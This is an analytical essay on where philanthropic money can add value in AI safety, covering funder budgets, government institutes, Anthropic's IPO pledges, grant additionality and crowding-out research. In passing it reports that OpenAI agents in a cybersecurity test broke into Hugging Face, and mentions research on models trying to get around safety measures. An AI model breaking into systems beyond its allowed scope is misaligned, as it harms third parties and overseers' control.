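# What philanthropy should fund in AI safety once companies and governments pay for the field

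## Who pays for AI safety work today

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. The technical work includes training models to behave as intended, studying how they arrive at their outputs, and testing whether they could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The policy work covers laws, standards and agreements between countries. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), employ their own safety teams. A few governments run institutes that test models and study their risks. University groups do some of the research, and nonprofits do much of the remaining work, including outside testing, training courses, policy papers and campaigning.

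For about a decade, most people doing AI safety work outside the AI companies relied on grants from a small number of donors. Now the companies have large safety teams, some governments have budgets for the subject, and shareholders in AI companies have promised very large gifts. What is left for donors to fund depends on who is already paying for what. The public figures on this are good for the British government, tolerable for philanthropy, and close to useless for the companies.

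### Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been by far the largest donor to AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. It began making AI safety grants in the mid-2010s, and AI safety is now one of about a dozen causes it funds. It has given more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare, according to an Associated Press report.

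Some of the work that money supported is now widely used in the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the change of name, lists Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford that testers run on models before release. It also lists Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress, and Redwood Research, which works on safety measures meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them. Two training organisations are included: MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had reached more than 4,500 people. The document was written to attract funders, so it lists successes, and the funder did not necessarily pay the full cost of the work it says it supported.

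In the same piece, Open Philanthropy acknowledged drawbacks to one donor being so large. It said it had been slow to see that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), had been giving in that area in the meantime. Some promising groups, such as certain conservative policy organisations, did not suit Good Ventures. Many grantees also wanted to get less than half their income from any single source, which is hard when one source has most of the money.

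The figures below are best estimates as of August 2026, pieced together from public grant lists and the funders' own announcements.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M (226 grants) | $1B | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Estimate, from a plan to give $1B to all causes |
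| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Macroscopic's own job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (89 grants) | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (27 grants) | $20M | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | Estimate |

Longview advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt pay for Schmidt Sciences, which gives mainly to academic researchers. Lightcone Commons is a new grant round that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process. Several other funders are much smaller: AISTOF, which has raised about $30 million over three years; the grant platform Manifund, at about $6 million a year; BlueDot's new grants programme, at perhaps $4 million;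 and the Long-Term Future Fund, at about $3 million.

The 2025 figures add up to roughly $550 million, with Coefficient providing a little under three-quarters. The 2026 figures add up to about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient providing a bit over half. Both totals are rough. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it publishes, so the true sum could be higher. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which now makes grants itself, and AISTOF sends some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose money is already counted in other entries. These overlaps look small next to $1.8 billion. The forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are a bigger source of uncertainty, since they together make up a third of the 2026 total. Longview's forecast assumes that the second half of 2026 will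 match an unusually busy first half.

A comparison with climate philanthropy gives a rough check on the order of magnitude. Coefficient estimated that climate mitigation received $9–15 billion from philanthropy in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. A 2025 total in the middle of that range is consistent with this estimate, but it allows for less growth between the two years than the donors' own accounts suggest.

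The total also depends on what counts as safety. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, which Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes as a five-year programme on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. At an average of $100 million a year it would rank with Macroscopic, but it is not in the table because most of it concerns AI's effects on society rather than the prevention of catastrophe. The table does include the OpenAI Foundation because of its "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

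### Governments

The best-funded state body is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways of reducing the risks. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The press often reports the £240 million total for those four later years as if it were a single payment on top of the annual budget. Until the autumn of 2026, the plan was to cut the institute's budget slightly and then hold it flat, which inflation would have turned into a larger cut.

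The October 2026 budget reversed that. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for AISI but did not give the period it covers. If the money covers the three years from 2027/28, which is a guess, AISI would have about £100 million a year. A longer period would mean less each year.

The £120 million was part of a larger package, and less of the rest is AI safety than the "AI security" label suggests. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, breaks down £415 million of "AI security" funding in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Of this, £165 million goes to biosecurity, £60 million to a National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. These defend against what people might do with AI, and a government worried about hackers and epidemics might have funded many of them anyway. The same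 plans, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), include £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. techUK also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute to the biosecurity work with up to £200 million in model credits and access, so the state and the labs partly overlap as sources of funding even here.

AISI spends most of its budget on its own work, but some goes to researchers elsewhere. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 grants of that size.

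The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column that argues for the British model, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year. A column is weak evidence for a budget figure, but if the figure is roughly right, the United States spends less than a sixth of what Britain does on its institute, despite being home to most of the frontier labs.

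The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with either. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, so its staff work on supervision and guidance as well as testing. It is also part of the European Commission and has no budget of its own, so its spending on safety is difficult to separate from the Commission's other digital work.

### The labs

No audited figure for any frontier lab's safety spending appears to be public. That's a large gap, since the idea that the labs now pay for the field depends on how much they spend.

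Headcounts don't show how much AI labs spend on safety. KSL puts Anthropic's at 5,300 employees, but that includes sales and infrastructure staff. Even a lab that wanted to publish a safety figure would have to decide what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Work on stopping users from extracting dangerous information is safety research, but large customers also require it before they buy. A lab's safety budget could vary several times over depending on what it included.

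Still, the labs probably spend large sums on safety. As a made-up example, if one in twenty of Anthropic's employees worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, that company alone would spend $265 million a year. That is more than all donors other than Open Philanthropy combined gave to AI safety in 2025. The total for all labs would look small next to philanthropy only under very pessimistic assumptions.

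But the labs spend their safety budgets on their own staff, models and priorities. A nonprofit that trains researchers, or a professor who needs computing time, gets none of that money unless a lab chooses to make a grant.

### Money from shares in AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing may change the supply of donations more than anything in the table above. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives a price of $83 a share and a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, counting all options and awards as shares.

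Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic and says the board may add another 2% of shares for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value. Employees can also pledge shares to charities they choose, and Anthropic matches their gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half of the employees take part.

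The $156 billion in that headline covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at about $95 a share, but leaves out the founders. At the listing price of $83, the fund's stake is worth about $70 billion, the matching shares about $46 billion and the employees' pledges about $20 billion. With the founders' $112 billion, the notional total is close to $250 billion.

Charities can spend almost none of this money yet. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, points out that the founders can withdraw their voluntary pledges. It also reports that the shares had fallen below the listing price by 24 November. Employees may fail to follow through, or may put their shares into donor-advised funds, where donors get an immediate tax deduction but sometimes take years to recommend a charity.

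The lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling straight after a listing, may also delay gifts. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The full schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* is more gradual. Up to 316 million shares could trade on the first day, and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. The largest single release, up to 3 billion shares, comes after Anthropic's results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus (mid-May), whichever is earlier. Employees who want to sell after the early windows must also file a trading plan in advance, and many then have to wait 60 days. Some gifts could therefore arrive this winter, but nonprofits would do better to budget for them in the second half of 2027.

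The biggest unknown is how much money will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees suggest that the main recipients will include safety research and groups close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good). Many of the groups close to effective altruism work on global health or animal welfare, and charities in both areas are already courting Anthropic's staff. The Public Benefit Fund may do less for safety than its size suggests. Anthropic has mentioned the labour market as an area of focus and payments to "specific populations" as a possible use, and it has ruled out lobbying and political giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

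But even a tenth of the $250 billion, spent on AI safety over ten years, would be $2.5 billion a year, more than all donors are likely to give the field in 2026. A hundredth would be $250 million a year.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is further along in one respect, since it has started paying. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) expected that stake to exceed $100 billion. The foundation's first $50 million initiative funded AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, none of which is safety work as defined here. By August 2026 it had announced about $130 million in grants against its $1 billion plan for the year, so the $250 million in the table is a guess about money that mostly had not been paid out.

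Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient is itself connected to this money because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but said in July, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role."

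### How far labs and governments fund the field

The idea that companies and governments pay for AI safety is most accurate for work on the models themselves. Labs pay for most of the work to make their own models safe, and the British government funds a serious testing programme. Donors were never the main funders of the labs' own safety work, so the growth of lab teams has not freed up much grant money. Donors did fund some of the tools that government testers now use, including Cybench, and governments could more plausibly take over that funding.

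The premise that companies and governments now pay for AI safety looks mostly false for work outside labs and government institutes. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund is only about as large as the giving of one of the smaller donors. Training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot, and policy research at think tanks, still appear to depend heavily on philanthropy, though this evidence comes from one donor's grant list and their full accounts might show more varied funding. Philanthropic funding has also tripled in a year, if the 2026 forecasts are even roughly right.

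Funding for AI safety depends as much on the country as on the kind of work. In Britain, researchers who test frontier models can work for a government employer that has funding until the end of the decade. In the EU, the state has taken on supervising the labs, which creates jobs for regulators but does not by itself pay for independent research. In the United States, the annual budget of CAISI, the federal institute, is one-fortieth of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2025, if the $10 million figure for CAISI is right.

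## How to tell whether a donor's money adds anything

A small public budget like CAISI's is not enough reason for a donor to fund the same work. Congress might raise the budget next year, the work might need a government's legal powers, or the people who could do it might all have jobs already. A donor who knows that the labs spend little on a problem also still has to work out what a grant would change.

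### Four tests for a grant

Additionality is the part of a grant's result that would not have happened without the grant. If a research group would have found the same money elsewhere within a month, the grant lets it start at most a month sooner, however good the research is.

Additionality is easy to confuse with neglectedness, which is how little money or effort a problem gets now. Coefficient Giving (2024) listed neglectedness among the qualities it looks for in a cause. Neglectedness works well enough for choosing between causes, but it can mislead about single grants. Suppose nobody has a test for whether AI agents tamper with their own activity logs, but two labs can't sell agents to banks next quarter without one. The problem is completely neglected today, yet a grant would only produce the test a few weeks sooner. AI policy research in Washington has many more funders, but a conservative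 think tank there may have to drop a project if the only donor whose money it can comfortably accept turns it down.

The independence test is whether the work loses value if a lab or a government pays for it. A technique for reading a model's internal workings is equally useful whoever paid for it, but a report on whether a lab kept to its own safety rules is worth less if the lab commissioned it, because readers can't tell whether the payment influenced the wording. Philanthropic money can cause a milder version of this problem. Coefficient Giving points out that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their politics and location, such as recognisably right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group, or recognisably European donors for a group working on European policy.

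Fit means what a donor can do that a lab or a ministry can't, such as deciding in a week, backing something that will probably fail, or paying for criticism of the government of the day. Donors don't always use that freedom. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used the acknowledgements in research papers to identify who had paid for work on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, at the University of California and at the Broad Institute, Harvard and MIT. Government agencies supported every level of the research, while philanthropies mostly added to public funding for developing the technology and did less to fund the basic biology. Acknowledgements can't show which funder made the difference to a project, but they suggest that donors often follow public money instead of filling the gaps it leaves.

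A donor's size also affects which grants suit it. Todd advised a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round around the end of 2024. Based on that experience, he thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent, as he wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Small donors could find such groups early and leave later, larger grants to Open Philanthropy. How quickly the work gets done also depends on the grantee. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving to companies and to nonprofits that have more resources and act faster than universities, so a donor's quick decision may speed up work less at a university.

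The last test is whether there are people able to use the money. If everyone qualified already has a job, a bigger grant budget mostly raises their pay or moves them between employers. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues) cites earlier work that raises this problem for government research funding. Coefficient Giving says progress in AI has brought many more qualified researchers into safety. Sometimes grantmakers are scarce too. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical safety nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire people for that area.

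### A worked example

In this made-up example, a donor can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. The first would build a detector that spots users trying to get a model's help with hacking. The second would develop a way for countries to check that each other's AI companies respect a treaty limit on training. The detector is worth twice as much as the treaty project, and both would stay useful for five years. Without the donor's money, there is an 80% chance that a lab would build the detector six months later, but only a 10% chance that somebody else would do the treaty project after the same delay.

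Six months is a tenth of five years. If no lab would have built the detector, the grant secures all of its value. If a lab would have built it six months later, the grant secures only the first tenth. Counting the detector's full value as 1, the two grants secure:

- Detector: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28
- Treaty project: 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.455

The general formula is V × [(1 − p) + p × d/T], where V is the project's value, p the chance that someone else does it anyway, d the delay before they do, and T how long the results stay useful. The less valuable project scores much higher here, but the ranking depends on the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows which changes make the detector score higher.

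| Assumption | Value in the example | The detector wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lab builds the detector anyway | 80% | below about 61% |
| Chance that someone else does the treaty project | 10% | above about 49% |
| Delay before someone else does either project | 6 months | above 20 months |
| Useful life of both results | 5 years | below 18 months |
| Value of the treaty project relative to the detector | 50% | below about 31% |
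| Value of the lab's detector relative to the donor's | 100% | below about 76% |

Some of these changes are small, and few people could say with confidence whether a lab is 80% or 60% likely to do something next year. The assumption about how long results stay useful is also weak. Tools built for today's models can be out of date within 18 months, and then a six-month head start is worth a lot. The formula also spreads the value evenly over time. If 40% of each project's value came in the first six months, say because the detector was ready for an important model release, the detector would score 0.52 and the treaty project 0.47.

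The last row of the table also applies the independence test. A lab may keep its detector to itself, or tune it to avoid annoying customers. If the lab's version gives everyone else only half the value of a public one, the grant adds 0.64, more than twice the original figure. So a project can be a good grant even if a lab will very probably do it, provided the lab's version would be clearly worse for everyone else.

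### Work the labs have a commercial reason to do

Much depends on the estimate of what a lab would do anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An argument that appeared in September holds that the incident changed which safety work is worth a donor's money. It treats lab spending as an equilibrium, a level that tends to return after somebody pushes it up or down:

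1. Labs have commercial reasons to pay for safety, since it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation.
2. A lab therefore spends on safety until another dollar there brings it no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.
3. If a donor pays for safety work that a lab has a commercial reason to do soon, the lab does less of it, and the total hardly changes.
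4. Incidents raise the commercial benefit of safety, so after Hugging Face the labs will do more kinds of safety work without a donor's help.

Donors should place less value on work that an AI lab could plausibly produce within a few months. Work keeps most of its value if it addresses extreme risks and does little to help labs sell today's models. This doesn't mean donors wasted their money in the past, because labs had much weaker commercial reasons to do this work until recently.

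Premise 2 is a strong assumption about how labs behave. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines a similar model, in which a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and picks the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. It warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way. A busy lab may ignore a safeguard that would sacrifice little usefulness because nobody there has had time to build it. In that case, outside work can get the safeguard adopted without displacing anything.

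The commercial reason may also be weak. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, from spring 2026, argued that safety had lost in the market and that the movement's bet on users, regulators and investors caring about it had failed. The Hugging Face incident came later and gave labs a new reason to worry about security, but it is much less clear whether that concern will last through the next race to release a model.

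A third problem arises when one lab's research would also help its competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, linked 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them. Firms did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. If AI labs behave the same way, they will do too little safety research that every lab could copy, even when they would all benefit from it.

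Research from outside AI gives premise 3 some support. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied how established American firms respond to science done in universities and public institutes. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal research budgets that came from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. They found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduced firms' demand for their own research, while people trained at universities increased innovation in firms. New abstract knowledge drew little or no response. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, a grant for a finished tool would be the most likely to replace work AI labs would otherwise do themselves, and a grant to train a researcher would be among the least likely. The findings may not carry over, though, because an AI lab in 2026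 is an unusual firm and safety tools differ from inventions that a competitor might sell.

A broader version of the equilibrium argument covers governments and the public as well as labs. It holds that visible incidents make people worry, worry leads to more safety work, and that work reduces incidents until people stop worrying. If so, even a grant that adds to the total amount of safety work can achieve little in the long run, because it removes the incidents that would have caused others to act. It might do some harm if it prevents a frightening but survivable incident that would have led to a treaty. On this view, donors should fund policy advocacy, ways of verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research that does little to prevent incidents with today's models.

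This version is much harder to accept. The same reasoning would count against putting sprinklers in buildings, since fewer fires mean less pressure for a strict fire code. This version works only if incidents are large enough to cause good laws but small enough to survive, and a donor can't arrange that. Governments can also respond to an incident with bad laws or none. Even on this argument, the adjustment may come late or overshoot. Without an estimate of how strongly governments respond, a donor can't say how much of a safety grant's benefit the lost pressure would cancel. The first version is still a useful warning, which a donor can apply by raising p in the formula for anything that resembles a lab's next product feature.

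### Where the lab's money goes

If a donor pays for a detector that a lab was about to build, the lab keeps the money it would have spent. The lab might spend that money on other safety work, in which case the donor has in effect paid for the lab's next safety priority. It might instead spend the money on more capable models, or lose less money that year.

If premise 2 is right, the lab has no particular reason to keep money freed by a grant in its safety budget. Suppose it spends that money the same way as the rest of its budget, with 5% going to safety. A $1 million grant for work the lab had an 80% chance of doing at the same cost would then free an expected $800,000, of which $40,000 would go back to safety and $760,000 to everything else. That $760,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The larger loss is that the donor could have spent the $1 million on something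 else.

A grant does more good if the lab's safety team is a fixed size, because it frees the team's researchers to move on to the next problem on their list. A donor can credit the grant with part of what they do there. In the worked example, if their next project were worth a quarter as much as the detector, the grant would gain another 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Its total would then be 0.48, just ahead of the treaty project, even after giving the treaty project the same kind of credit. Donors would therefore benefit from asking safety staff at the labs what they would do with the freed time, if the staff are free to answer.

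Publishing the work saves money for every lab that would otherwise have built its own version. That is bad if the donor thinks the labs are racing recklessly. A donor who thinks one lab is much more responsible than the others might be glad to save it money, but published work would save its rivals money too.

### What economists have found about crowding out

Crowding out happens when one funder's money causes another to spend less on the same thing. Most economic research on it is about how private donations change when a government gives a charity a grant. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much the charity can spend, so they give a dollar less for every dollar the government gives. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that this doesn't hold if people also enjoy giving or want others to see them give. Crowding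 out is also hard to measure. For example, a disaster brings the Red Cross more money from both governments and donors, which makes it look as if one attracts the other.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used data on more than 8,000 American charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. Andreoni later attributed about 70% of that fall to charities doing less fundraising once they had the grant. Their *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* found that donations fell by nearly a dollar for each dollar of grants, again mostly because charities did less fundraising. Gifts from individuals barely changed, but gifts from other charities were among those that fell.

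In a British study, by contrast, grants seem to have attracted other money. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith looked at more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application, so the economists could compare winners with charities that had scored about as well but got nothing. The winners' total income rose and stayed higher after the year of the award, most clearly among charities with incomes under £1 million. Andreoni suggests that a grant can act as a sign of quality. A large early gift can also assure other donors that an expensive project will go ahead.

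Estimates of how government funding affects donations depend heavily on the method of study. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that in experiments an extra dollar of government support went with a fall of 64 cents in donations, while in other data it went with a rise of 6 cents. In the usual experiment, as described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a participant, often a student, divides a sum of money with a stranger, and the experimenters vary how much each of them starts with. The participant knows exactly what the stranger already has, whereas most people who give to a charity have little idea of its other income. The large AI safety funders look at a grantee's budget and at each other's grants, so in this respect they may be closer to the participants than to ordinary donors.

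Public research funding has generally attracted other money. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, studied American universities that award doctorates. They used earlier funding levels to help isolate the effect of federal money, and estimated that a 1% rise in federal funding went with 0.41% more research money from nonprofits and 0.47% more from industry. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimated that each extra federal dollar brought in another 33 cents from elsewhere, partly because other funders seemed to treat a federal grant as a sign of quality.

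Babina and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, focusing on those whose narrow field suddenly and temporarily lost at least 40% of its federal funding. Compared with researchers whose fields had no such cut, their total funding fell by 14%. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, so companies and other private sources replaced part of the lost money. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, with the loss concentrated in more basic and more cited work, and became roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent. More than 40% of the patents owned by private companies belonged to the company that funded the research. A donor who counts on industry to replace public money should therefore expect it to replace only part of that money and to fund different, less open research.

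Only part of this carries over to AI safety, because the studies mostly follow government money to charities or universities, while the main question here is how labs and governments respond to donors. The point about fundraising probably carries over, since the head of a small nonprofit with a two-year grant has every reason to stop looking for money and get on with the work. A donor can check for that by asking a grantee what funding it will stop applying for. The other figures are best used as a range. Crowding out of 75% or more is possible, but a grant can also bring in other funders, so a donor needs to look at the case before assuming either.

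### What Good Ventures declines to fund

When one donor supplies most of a field's money, other donors can add something by funding work it declines. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, though it was not closing any whole programme. It said that its leaders had taken on too many areas and had too little time and energy for each, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. Good Ventures made this choice itself, so Open Philanthropy's staff might still have thought the grants worthwhile.

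Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but Todd compiled one for AI safety. It included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could have moral standing, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community (a movement concerned with clear reasoning, centred on the website LessWrong). Other work also got less money than it might have. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear under American influence, foundations cannot give to political campaigns, and most "agent foundations" research (theory about how goal-directed systems reason and act) fell below Open Philanthropy's bar. Todd guessed that groups on his list had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that, in the grant round he advised on, their projects had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded.

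Moskovitz explained his reasons more fully in the comments on Berger's linkpost *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He had found that each new area caused him stress and took energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He felt responsible for what he funded and had disagreed with too many outcomes to leave the decisions to others. He cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that this amounted to a blacklist of certain methods and associations, even for people working on AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he had tried a more selective approach and it hadn't worked, and that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than carry on.

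Good Ventures was not claiming that the work was poor, so a donor without the same worries could reasonably expect to find good projects there that the largest funder had left for personal reasons. Coefficient Giving goes further, claiming that it can usually point outside donors to grants that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It makes this claim in an appeal for new funders and gives no calculation for it.

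When a grantee limits Good Ventures to half of its income, a dollar from another donor can let it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This informal match doubles what the grantee gets, but not necessarily what the field gets. If Good Ventures would otherwise have given its dollar to another AI safety group, the match adds only the difference in value between what the two groups would do with that dollar.

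Other donors have filled some of the gaps left by Good Ventures. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* describes how Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost money for work on insects and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, took over funding for the insect work through 2026. The group's research on digital sentience raised some money but had no long-term commitments. A refusal by Good Ventures therefore doesn't mean that nobody else will pay, and other donors may support one project at an organisation but not another.

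In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and some research on the long-run future. He did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was already directing other donors' money to such work. Todd's list, though accurate in 2024, is therefore a poor guide to 2026. Before funding a group on it, a donor should ask whether the group has applied to Coefficient since October 2025 and, if it was rejected, what reason it was given.

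## Paying for independent evaluation of the labs

Some work stays short of money because the party with the most reason to pay for it is the wrong one to pay. Independent evaluation, in which a body that a lab does not control tests its models or investigates its conduct, is the plainest example. The argument for donors to fund it runs as follows:

1. A lab benefits from favourable findings, because customers, investors and regulators read them.
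2. An evaluator that depends on the lab's fees is under pressure to produce them.
3. A government could pay instead, but it may lack access to the models, qualified staff, or the political freedom to publish bad news.
4. Donors should therefore pay.

Labs have an interest in favourable findings, but they also need accurate ones. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's network needs to know how they did it. The conflict of interest starts when the findings become public. Even then, which findings are favourable depends on the reader. News that a lab's models are improving faster than they did last year may please investors and alarm a regulator.

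The claim about governments is truer of the United States than of Britain. Details about advanced AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September 2026, the US Senate heard evidence on AI agent incidents from the president of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Britain's AISI has staff and a budget, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised model credits for British biosecurity work, which gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with them.

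Governments that are short of staff can also hire outside evaluators, so donors don't necessarily have to pay for the work. AISI is one of METR's funders, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical advice.

### What happens when the client pays

The best evidence that fees bias an evaluator comes from other trades. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the rules for a random half of the factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

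Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the central fund would have achieved alone.

Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison of how ratings differ depending on who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings until Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose and the gap closed. The rise was concentrated in bonds where Standard & Poor's had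 more to gain, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

The common argument that an auditor won't risk its reputation for one client is strongest when the auditor has hundreds of clients. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and an evaluator that earned equal income from five of them would lose a fifth of its income if one left. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than smokestack pollution readings, since the lab may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anybody wants to check.

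So the premise about fees is sound, but the argument leaves out the pressure a lab can exert by controlling access. A lab decides who sees its unreleased models and internal records, and who talks to its staff. An evaluator that has never taken a fee can still lose that access, and no donor can replace it.

### What evaluators accept from labs

METR is unusually strict about who funds it. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and pooled funds such as Longview's. It does accept extensive free use of the labs' models for its evaluations and other research.

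METR's rule on gifts from lab employees used to be looser. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives METR faced. Refusing the gifts removes the direct link but not every indirect one, since a foundation or pooled fund may hold money made from AI shares.

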